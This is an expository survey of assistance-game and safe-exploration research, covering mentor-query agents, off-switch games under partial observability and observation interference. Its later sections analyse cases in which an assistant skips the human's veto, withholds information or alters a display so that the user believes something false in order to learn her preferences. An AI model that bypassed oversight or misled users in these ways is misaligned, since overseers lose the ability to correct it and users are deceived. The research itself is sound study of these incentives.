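In 2020, Arnaud Fickinger and colleagues defined multi-principal assistance games, in which one assistant serves several people whose reward functions differ. If the assistant maximises the sum of their rewards, each person has a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben share a pot. Ann values tea 0.6 more than coffee, and Ben values coffee 1 more than tea, so the assistant should make coffee. If Ann can act as though she values tea 2 more than coffee, the assistant will make tea, and she will gain 0.6 while Ben loses 1.

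This is hard to prevent. A theorem in voting theory from the 1970s shows that when three or more outcomes can win, every deterministic voting rule either lets a single person decide or sometimes rewards people for misrepresenting their preferences. Fickinger and colleagues point to a partial remedy. In their game, people show their preferences by making real choices, so Ann has to give up some reward to exaggerate. The more she has to give up, the less she gains by misleading the assistant. She may still mislead it when the group's decision matters much more to her than the demonstration.

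Even if everyone is honest, choices under Boltzmann rationality reveal only the product of β and the reward, so someone who cares twice as much and chooses half as reliably behaves in exactly the same way. Suppose Ann's preference for tea and Ben's for coffee appear equally strong in their choices. The assistant should make the drink that the less reliable chooser prefers, because that person cares more. An error in β that is harmless when the assistant serves one person may therefore cause it to favour the wrong person when it serves two.

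RLHF has the same problem when it fits one reward model to many people's judgments. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues, including Hadfield-Menell, showed in 2023 that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks each option by how often it beats the others. A response that most people slightly prefer may therefore rank above one that a minority strongly prefers.

Defenders of assistance games can fairly point out that parliaments, courts and families also combine preferences that nobody can measure on a common scale, using procedures that people accept. An assistant could follow such a procedure, but its designer could not learn it by observing each person more closely, because it comes from people's agreement about what is fair.

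### Whether preferences are the right target

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences are a poor summary of what people value. Two women may both choose tea over coffee, one because she dislikes coffee and the other because her doctor has told her to avoid it. Their rankings are the same, but only the second woman's will change if her doctor's advice changes. Some values may also have no common scale, so that a person has no settled ranking for a reward function to represent. The theory of rational choice also provides no test of which preferences are acceptable, since someone can be consistent in wanting to read her colleague's private messages.

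"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" (2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Such an assistant could refuse to open a colleague's messages for a user without calculating whether the user's curiosity outweighs the harm.

Part of the objection depends on a narrow meaning of "preference". Russell uses the word in a broad sense that can include reasons, duties and the interests of others. A richer reward function could represent the doctor's advice as a feature. This answers the example of the two women, but it does not produce a ranking when a person has none, or decide whose preferences should prevail in the example of the messages.

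A stronger reply is that standards have to be interpreted too. The people who negotiate a standard for assistants will think of some situations and miss others, as Alice did with lava. In those they missed, the assistant has to use what they wrote and the cases they had in mind to work out what they would have wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to solve this problem for a single designer. Replacing preferences with agreed standards would change what the assistant has to infer and from whom, but the assistant would still have to infer it from what people say and do.

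## Agents that copy a mentor or ask for help, 2019 onwards

A surgical robot or a car on a public road can make mistakes that no one can undo. Most of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that every mistake is recoverable, like bringing coffee to a tea drinker, either because the machine can always get back to where it was or because someone resets the world after each attempt.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why a machine needs help when its mistakes can be permanent. The machine has two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing indicates which is which. Without help, the machine can find out only by trying one, and it can't then reverse the choice. A mentor who knows the right action solves the problem,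 provided that the machine asks before it acts.

### The danger of guaranteed optimality

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to a learning machine, or agent, that explores by itself. It considers agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent's expected future reward approaches the best that anyone could get from the agent's current position. An agent that has fallen into a trap can still meet this standard, because nobody could do better from inside the trap.

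Even this lenient guarantee is dangerous. Suppose the agent has pressed a red button ten times, gained nothing, and decides never to press it again. In one possible world, everything so far would have looked the same, but the eleventh press would bring the maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped at ten would fall short of the best in that world for the rest of its life, so an agent with the guarantee cannot stop at ten. The same argument applies after any number of presses and to any other sequence of actions, so the agent has to keep trying everything forever. If each press has a 1% chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 100 presses is 37%, and its chance of surviving 500 is 0.7%.

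Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. This means the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find a way to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring.

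An agent that maximises expected reward under Bayesian beliefs may conclude that another experiment is not worth the risk. It then stops exploring and has no guarantee of asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. As an example of the same behaviour, one of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, although it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal.

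The theorem gives no timescale, and it covers only agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. A designer who knew what the red button did could build that knowledge into the agent. But the argument shows that an agent that could do permanent harm should not be required to be optimal in every environment.

### Mentee

Cohen and colleagues propose the more modest goal of doing at least as well as a mentor. In 2019, Vanessa Kosoy had proposed an agent that takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This works if the world has few enough states for each to recur. In a real kitchen, the exact state never recurs, because the time is later and there is less milk in the jug.

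Their own agent, Mentee, has beliefs about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs. It learns by handing control to the mentor for a while and watching what she does and what happens, never by experimenting.

How often it does this depends on how much it expects to learn. Let b be its belief in each pair of a world model ν and a mentor model π, and let b′ be its belief after watching her for m steps. The information gained is

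$$IG = \sum_{\nu,\pi} b'(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{b'(\nu,\pi)}{b(\nu,\pi)}$$

The expected information gain is zero if watching the mentor would not change Mentee's beliefs. Mentee calculates this gain for watching her over periods of many lengths, and the larger the gains are, the more likely it is to hand control to her. If Mentee has watched her make tea a hundred times, the expected gain from watching her make another cup is almost zero, but it is large if someone installs an unfamiliar oven.

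Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee handing control to the mentor falls to zero, and that its long-run expected reward is at least what the mentor would earn from the same position. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Once it has nothing left to learn from watching the mentor, it can accurately predict what would happen if she took over. It then leaves her policy only for one it expects to be at least as good, and its predictions about its own policy become accurate too.

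They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave a reward of 1 three times out of four, and others were traps that took away 30 points at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulated runs, Mentee's average reward was higher than the mentor's and higher than those of three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The test shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task, as long as she is safe, though one who moves at random is easy to beat.

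Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but the rest of its behaviour has no such protection. It maximises reward averaged over its models, so it may walk into a trap if most of them wrongly predict that it is harmless.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this weakness by changing how the agent chooses its actions. Their agent selects world models in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold c. It values each plan by the worst result any of these models predicts, and picks the plan whose worst result is best.

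Suppose an assistant has to descale the kettle and can use the usual cleaner or a new one. It has three models of what will happen:

| | Model 1 (60%) | Model 2 (30%) | Model 3 (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual cleaner | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New cleaner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.78 |

An agent that maximises expected reward uses the new cleaner. With c at 95%, the pessimistic agent has to consider all three models. The worst result for the new cleaner is then 0, so the agent uses the old one. With c at 80%, it only has to consider the top two models. The worst result for the new cleaner is then 0.8, so the agent uses it.

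A pessimistic agent acting alone would try very little, so this agent also has a mentor. At each step it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to its beliefs, and calculates the reward she would get if both were correct. It lets the mentor act if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. In the kettle example with c at 95%, its own value is 0.5. If the drawn models give the mentor a value of 0.8 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, there is a 15% chance that it lets her act. It always lets her act if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

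Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to make something happen. Let E be an event that has never occurred, such as the kettle exploding. Imagine a copy of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, the copy predicts everything exactly as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If the agent's top models include the copy, any plan that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent will choose another plan or hand over to the mentor. If w<sub>E</sub> is the prior probability of the copy, then

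$$P(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-c}{w_E}$$

The designers do not have to describe E or even think of it. For example, the vacuum robot's designer did not foresee that it would dump its dirt back on the floor. If nobody had ever done that before, a sufficiently pessimistic robot would probably not be the first to do it. The models only need to be complex enough to represent a world in which E matters.

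The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If the copy has a prior probability of one in a thousand, the agent needs a c of 99.999% to keep the risk from this one event below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the agent starts with a much stronger belief in the true world. This helps only up to a point, because the mentor's actions raise the probabilities of the true world and the copy in the same proportion. If the true world starts out a thousand times as probable as the copy, the copy can never reach more than about 0.1%. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent will be just as reluctant to cause an unprecedented benefit as an unprecedented harm.

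Cohen and Hutter prove that the pessimistic agent's expected reward in the long run is at least the mentor's, and that the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. They give no bound on how long this takes. The agent can match the mentor despite its pessimism because, as evidence accumulates, any model that remains among the most probable must be accurate about the policies the agent keeps observing. The agent's worst-case estimate of those policies' value therefore approaches their true value.

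They have no general theorem that the agent will do better than its mentor, but they expect that it often can, because it sees the rewards and can favour whichever of her actions bring the highest ones. They prove that it does in one example, where a mentor tosses a coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 0.5, so she averages 0.75. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. A highly pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take, so it has to outdo her by choosing better among the actions she already takes.

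### The cautious imitator

Mentee and the pessimistic agent both receive a numerical reward after each step, unlike the assistant in an assistance game. If nobody can supply a reward that people trust, an agent can still copy the mentor. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning assumed that the environment restarts, so no mistake was permanent. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) removes that assumption.

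Their imitator keeps a belief over models of the mentor and takes a set of the most probable ones seriously. For each action, it looks up the lowest probability that any of these models gives, and takes the action with that probability. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one, and it uses the remainder to ask the mentor to act. Suppose there are three plausible models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Imitator |
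|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Action B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ask the mentor | – | – | – | 0.2 |

If one of the three models is correct, the imitator never takes an action by itself more often than the mentor would. When the times it asks for help are included, the probability of an action can exceed hers by at most a fifth of her probability, so the pair never takes an action that she would never take. For example, if model 2 is correct, the imitator takes A by itself 60% of the time. It also asks the mentor 20% of the time, and she chooses A in 60% of those cases, which adds 12%. The total is 72%, compared with 60% for the mentor alone.

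An imitator that averaged its models would lack this property. Suppose it has three equally probable models, and two give a dangerous action no chance while the third gives it 3%. The minimum is zero, but the average is 1%, so the imitator would probably take the action within a few hundred steps.

In a toy test, Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each client wants a certain mixture of features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and leaves once it becomes clear that the recommendations no longer follow that mixture. The imitator started with about half a million models of the travel agent's habits. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

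The proven bounds are far looser than this. Cohen and colleagues show that if the probability of asking at each step is cubed, the sum of these cubes over the imitator's whole life has a finite expected value, so questions must become rarer even if they never stop. For the toy test, assuming that every model starts out equally probable, their formula limits this expected sum to about 10<sup>50</sup>. They also prove that events that are very unlikely with the mentor in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. However, the limit on an event's probability under the imitator shrinks only with the logarithm of its probability under the mentor, so it is informative only for events that she would almost never cause. The theorems establish that such an imitator can exist in a world without restarts, but the evidence that it asks at a reasonable rate comes from the toy test, in which the true mentor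 was one of the models.

### Catastrophes whose probability nobody sees

Bayesian agents need a list of candidate models that contains the truth, and they have to update their belief in each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes an agent that doesn't keep such beliefs. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it her action. The payoff μ is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent never learns μ, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred.

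The agent's score is the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is the mentor's product minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Here π<sup>m</sup> is the mentor's policy and y<sub>t</sub> is what the agent does in round t. Plaut, Zhu and Russell require the total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows. The usual standard in learning theory is that the average regret per round goes to zero, which is far too weak when a mistake can be catastrophic. An agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds has an error rate of 1%, but if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.6%.

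The agent needs some reason to think that advice about one situation applies to another. They assume *local generalisation*, which says that if the mentor's action in x′ is used in x, the extra risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably applies to a spot of 3.1 mm. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could hold only if the measure of distance put the two spots far apart. The agent needs to know how far the present situation is from the ones it has asked about, but it does not need to know L.

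Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the agent asks the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In that case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor is certain to avoid.

In their construction, a situation is a number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many small sections. In each section one of two actions is safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, an L of 1 and 1,000 questions, the agent asks no questions in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess in those sections and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong guess reduces its chance of surviving the round by an average of 0.000025, and together they reduce its chance of surviving all the rounds to about 1 in 77,000.

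The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn. A standard measure of complexity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the possible policies include every combination of answers. The VC dimension of "brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" is 1, because no fixed distance makes a driver brake for the farther of two obstacles but not the nearer. Plaut and colleagues prove that the regret and the rate at which the agent asks for help go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated on particular points. If an adversary may choose each situation exactly, they instead require a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension, to be finite.

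The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight. In a few rounds chosen at random, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with her. In the other rounds, it draws a policy according to the weights and checks which action that policy would take. It then finds the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks for help again. Otherwise it takes the action. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each one does, so the frequency of mistakes multiplied by the harm per mistake shrinks to zero.

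### High reward in a world with no way back

In the 2024 model, the agent and the mentor face the same sequence of situations, but in reality an agent's actions determine which situations it meets. The extension by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues gives the agent and the mentor separate runs from the same starting point, in an MDP where it may be impossible to return from some states. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret grows by one point with every step. Plaut and colleagues note that the performance guarantees for Cohen and Hutter's agent are easier to meet, because they compare the agent with the mentor from whatever state the agent has reached, so an agent already in Hell would meet them.

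Their proof starts with a standard learner that sees the right answer in every round. They show that it still works if it asks for the answer only occasionally, then add the check for unfamiliar situations, which makes it avoid catastrophe in the sense of the 2024 paper. Without changing the algorithm further, they prove that an agent with this guarantee must also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem, where regret is measured as a sum of payoffs.

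This works because the agent never sees its payoffs, so its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. One such function could represent the chance of moving into a desirable set of states. If the agent does almost as well as the mentor on all such functions, it must visit nearly the same states as she would. Its actions in those states are also nearly as good as hers, so its total reward cannot be much lower than the mentor's.

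Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for a world with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. Kosoy's earlier result covered a finite number of states, but its agent can do much better than the mentor. That agent approaches the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. Plaut and colleagues' agent sees no rewards and aims only to match the mentor.

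The rate of progress depends heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The limit on questions grows as T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. Ignoring constant factors, this allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps if n is 1, about 534,000 if n is 10, and about 934,000 if n is 100. The limit on regret in the catastrophe problem falls as T<sup>−1/(2n+2)</sup>, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With ten dimensions, halving this limit takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but suggest that recorded examples could spare the mentor many of the early questions.

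### Four ways of learning from a mentor

Asking for help requires different things of the mentor from the methods in earlier sections, and provides different guarantees.

| | What the machine learns | What it assumes of the mentor | What the theory guarantees | Can it surpass her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Her policy | Her policy is worth copying and is among the candidates | The cautious imitator comes to act as she does, with high probability | No, by design |
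| Inverse reinforcement learning | Her reward function | Her behaviour follows from her reward by a known rule | Abbeel and Ng's method performs nearly as well as she does | Yes, if it infers the right reward and plans better |
| Assistance game | A belief about her reward, while it helps her | She knows her reward and plays her part of an optimal pair | The pair does at least as well, on average, as she could alone | Yes, by acting on what it learns about her reward |
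| Mentor queries | What she does, and in some designs what follows from it | She avoids catastrophe | In the long run it does about as well as she does or better, and asks ever less often | Yes, if it sees rewards; otherwise it aims only to match her |

An assistance game offers the most, but it also requires the most, since a wrong model of the person can lead the assistant to the wrong goal. A machine that asks a mentor for help can work without a theory of how her wishes produce her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann object that observing a person's behaviour cannot show which parts of it reflect her wishes and which are mistakes, but this does not apply to a machine that never tries to separate them. However, the standard that the machine has to meet then includes the mentor's mistakes.

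### When the mentor errs

The 2024 guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is unsafe. If she runs a one-in-a-thousand risk in each round, her chance of getting through 1,000 rounds safely is 37%, and an agent that matched her perfectly would do no better. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that any high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be best to avoid the application.

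A single error by the mentor can also remove the pessimistic agent's protection, because the theorem covers only events that have never happened. If the mentor causes such an event once, the imagined world in which it ends all reward is refuted, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing it again. The mentor may also receive control in a situation she would never have got into by herself, where her usual good judgment is less reliable.

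In one respect, the mentor's task is easier with these agents than with an off switch. To use the switch, she has to recognise that the machine is about to do something disastrous. Cohen and Hutter point out that she may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions even though she would never carry it out herself, because it is so complicated. The pessimistic agent relies on her not to carry it out, which is much easier for her than recognising the danger when the machine is more capable than she is.

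### The cost of computing and asking

Computation is the most immediate obstacle to all of these designs. In their general form, Mentee and the pessimistic agent compare an infinite list of possible worlds, and Cohen and Hutter say that the pessimistic agent is tractable only with a very simple class of models. The 2024 algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoids beliefs about worlds but weighs a large collection of policies. With a VC dimension of 10, one-dimensional situations and a million rounds, their upper bound on its size is about 10<sup>56</sup>. They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which no existing detector can do.

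Experimenters have therefore used rougher signals to decide when a machine should give up control. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe several such systems, all in environments that restart. In 2017, Jiakai Zhang and Kyunghyun Cho trained a program to predict an imitator's errors, and the imitator asked for help whenever the prediction exceeded a threshold. Kunal Menda and colleagues (2019) had a group of imitators hand over control when they disagreed too much, which resembles the cautious imitator's rule.

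The imitator built by Ryan Hoque and colleagues (2021) asks for help, then leaves the mentor in charge until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. The mentor acts for more steps in total, but in fewer and longer stretches, which is often more convenient.

The theoretical guarantees do not account for that convenience. They cover the number of questions but not the burden of answering them, and even if the rate of questions falls towards zero, someone may still have to be available for as long as the machine runs. Plaut and colleagues considered combining the number of questions and the regret into one objective, but found no clear way to set the trade-off.

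In an assistance game, the bother of answering is part of the human's reward, and this determines how sure the assistant must be before it acts without asking. In the kitchen example, where switching on the right machine is worth 1 and the wrong one −2, suppose answering a question reduces the woman's reward by 0.1. Asking first is then worth 0.9. Acting at once is worth 3p − 2, where p is the probability that she wants the more likely drink, so the assistant should ask until it is about 97% sure. It can calculate this only because it knows how bad a wrong drink would be for her, and an agent facing an unfamiliar catastrophe does not know how bad that would be.

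## When human and assistant each see only part of the situation, 2024 and 2025

In the 2016 game, both players see the whole state of the world, and the human's reward parameter θ is the only private information. The woman in the kitchen, for example, can always see which machines are on. Real assistants and their users rarely share such a complete view. An assistant that installs software reads error messages that its user never opens, and the user knows things about her computer that nobody has told the assistant.

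Rohin Shah and colleagues' 2020 definition of the assistance game allows for gaps in what the players see, but they did not study the consequences. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) worked out several consequences in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. In a partially observable assistance game, each player receives an observation every round instead of seeing the state. The definition adds to the 2016 list a rule that gives the probability of each pair of observations. A player's policy can depend only on what that player has seen and done.

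The game is much harder to solve when each player sees only part of the situation. The 2016 shortcut required an assistant with no private information, so without it the game is as hard as a general decentralised POMDP. If the players could tell each other everything, the game would again become an ordinary POMDP, which is still hard but probably much less so. The papers in this section therefore prove general theorems and work through small examples.

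### The File Deletion Game

In the original off-switch game, an assistant that is unsure of the human's preferences always does at least as well by waiting for a rational human's decision as by acting alone. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Andrew Garber, Rohan Subramani and colleagues show that this result depends on the human knowing everything relevant that the assistant knows.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. It can run the code, ask her whether to run it, or give up, which is worth 0. Running the code is worth:

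| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

Suppose the assistant always asks. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of 3 or −5, an average of −1, so she refuses and the pair earns 0. A user with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or 5, an average of 2, so she agrees. The two versions are equally likely, so the pair earns 1 on average.

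Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The result changes only for legacy code on version 1.0, which she used to refuse because she couldn't tell it from the code that would crash her computer. The pair now earns 3 in that case, which raises the average to 1.75. Garber and colleagues report that this is the only optimal pair of policies.

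The assistant has exactly the same goals as the human, and she makes no mistakes given what she knows. It bypasses her because her veto would block a good action along with a bad one. If it never asked her, its average reward would be at most 0.5, so it still needs her judgment about modern code.

### More information does not always mean more deference

Two extreme cases are simple. If the human knows everything relevant that the assistant has observed, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always waits for her. The original off-switch game is an example. If instead the assistant knows everything relevant that she has observed, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits. Both results hold even if neither of them knows the full state.

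It would be natural to expect the assistant to wait more as the human learns more, but this is not always true. Garber and colleagues change the example so that there are three equally likely versions and two new kinds of code:

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always asking. She agrees on 2.0 and refuses otherwise, for an average of 1. If she can see the whole number, she can also agree on 1.1, where code B works well. The assistant now does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which she refuses on version 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one that loses 5, for an average of 1.33. If the assistant still always asked, the average would be 1.17.

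The extra digit made a better combination of cases possible, but the pair could reach it only if the assistant asked less. In other games, the better combination requires the assistant to ask more, so withholding information from it can make it defer less. For example, a bug-fixing assistant that can't distinguish "some" bugs from "many" goes ahead without asking in both cases. If it can tell them apart, it asks an expert programmer for permission when there are only some, because going ahead might then do more harm than good.

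Better information never lowers the best average result the pair could achieve, but this is only guaranteed if the human understands what the assistant's policy implies. In the File Deletion Game, for instance, she has to infer from being asked that the code is modern. Experiments on strategic reasoning suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance often think only a step or two ahead, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who infers nothing from being asked. The reversals in deference still occur with her, and giving her more information can make the result worse.

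Their example has six equally likely cases:

| | The assistant sees A | The assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| She sees 1 | 1 | 1 |
| She sees 2 | 2 | −3 |
| She sees 3 | −4 | −4 |

If she can tell all three rows apart, she refuses in row 2, where the average is −0.5, and the pair earns an average of 0.33. If she can't tell row 1 from row 2, she agrees in both because their combined average is positive. The assistant then asks only when it sees A and gives up when it sees B, which raises the pair's average to 0.5, so an assistant that could choose how much to show her would have a reason to show her less.

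### What changes when they can talk

If the assistant in the File Deletion Game could tell the user which kind of code it had, she could make every decision correctly and the average payoff would rise to 2. The average would also be 2 if she told the assistant her version and let it decide. In general, if one player can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely decide alone.

Limited communication has less predictable effects. Extra messages never lower the best achievable payoff, but Garber and colleagues state that giving the assistant more messages can make it wait less. It might use them to distinguish two risky cases for the human and handle a third case itself. With the payoffs printed in their example, this plan only ties with always waiting, but slightly reducing the smallest losses breaks the tie. In another of their examples, the assistant waits less because the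 human can no longer send a one-bit message.

These examples prove that such reversals are possible, but the paper leaves open whether they are common. It also assumes a single round in which asking carries no penalty. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave had argued in 2022 that the original off-switch results depend on feedback carrying no penalty. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties for asking and for oversight in a game where both sides have private information.

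### Observation interference

Emmons and colleagues consider an assistant that can affect what the human sees, whereas so far it could only decide whether to ask. They say an action *interferes with observations* if the assistant had another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward that would have given the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, by deleting parts or adding noise, without knowing the true state. For example, a full error log is more informative than its first line.

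"Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games" avoids the word "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. Interference with her observations leaves her less certain, but it does not have to give her false beliefs.

Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference, and the user can take what she sees at face value. Suppose the assistant has to install CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics chips, on a machine where logging is off. The installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns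 logging on, she can run it only when the installation has worked, and the average is 0.5, so the optimal assistant turns logging on and lets her see its failures.

### Hiding options to convey what the assistant knows

Suppose instead that the user asks for a list of the available CUDA versions. Only some are compatible with her other software, and the assistant knows which, but it can only tell her by removing versions from the list. If four are available and one is compatible, she has a one in four chance of picking the right one from the full list. If the assistant removes the other three, she is certain to pick the compatible one.

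Each removal counts as interference, because the user could have produced the shorter list from the longer one herself. But every optimal pair of policies in this game requires this interference. The user only has to install a version she can see, so she doesn't need to know that the assistant is filtering the list or to have agreed on a code with it.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a free and unlimited channel from the assistant to the human removes this incentive, in that some optimal pair of policies never uses an interfering action. In the example, the assistant would show her the full list and tell her which version to choose. They don't think this solves the problem in practice, because messages take time to read and people may not understand them.

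They also prove, without assuming a channel, that every partially observable assistance game has at least one optimal pair of policies without interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of each action. For example, suppose the user knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions from the list. The short list then tells her which versions are compatible, which she couldn't have learned from the full list. The policy hides the names of versions that won't work, but it isn't strictly less informative than showing everything, so it doesn't count as interference.

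The proof starts from an optimal pair in which the assistant interferes at the level of its policy. If the assistant switches to the more informative policy, the human can ignore the extra information and act as she did before, so their reward stays the same. The proof then selects, from the optimal policies, one that leaves her least uncertain about the world, so no replacement can be more informative.

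This guarantees only that an optimal policy of this kind exists. A trained assistant may not find it, and other optimal policies may not share its openness. The user also has to know the policy to benefit from the information it conveys. If she doesn't know how the assistant filters the list, she can't tell whether the assistant removed a missing version or that version was never available.

### Staging a choice to learn a preference

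An assistant may also interfere because it needs information from the human. In another example, a user chooses between two computers on a shared cluster. The cluster's computers are built around either graphics chips or ordinary processors, and the ordinary processors may be made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about the type and slightly about the brand. The assistant knows neither preference and will later have to choose a type for her.

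Today both computers have ordinary processors, so if she chooses the brand she likes, the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters later. But the assistant can alter the display so that one computer appears to have graphics chips, and her choice then reveals which type she wants.

The right brand today is worth 1 and the right type later is worth 10. If each preference is equally likely, an honest display earns 1 today and an average of 5 later, because the assistant has to guess. The altered display earns 10 later but an average of only 0.5 today, because she can't choose by brand. The assistant therefore gains an average of 4.5 by misrepresenting her options.

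This also counts as interference at the level of the whole policy. It does not contradict the theorem, because an honest optimal pair exists. The user could pick the first computer if she prefers graphics chips and the second if she doesn't, whatever their brands. But she would have to give up her immediate preference to follow a code that she and the assistant had somehow agreed on. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible. They look instead at a human who chooses whatever gives her the most immediate reward when her choice won't affect the state of the world. With such a human, every optimal pair in this game involves interference.

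Letting the assistant send messages doesn't help here, because she has the missing information. They prove that if both players can communicate freely, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which she acts on her immediate preferences and takes her observations at face value, and the assistant never interferes. In the example, she could tell it which type she prefers. Asking her once would be easy, but they are concerned with assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would burden her.

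Interference is hard to distinguish from deception in this case. A user who trusts the altered display wrongly believes that a computer has graphics chips. She could avoid this false belief if she knew the assistant's policy, but most people would call the display deceptive even if it served her interests.

### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The last incentive they study can arise even when both players know the same things. A user has to choose between two options for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better option. After reading the summary, she values the better option at 4, the average of 1 and 7.

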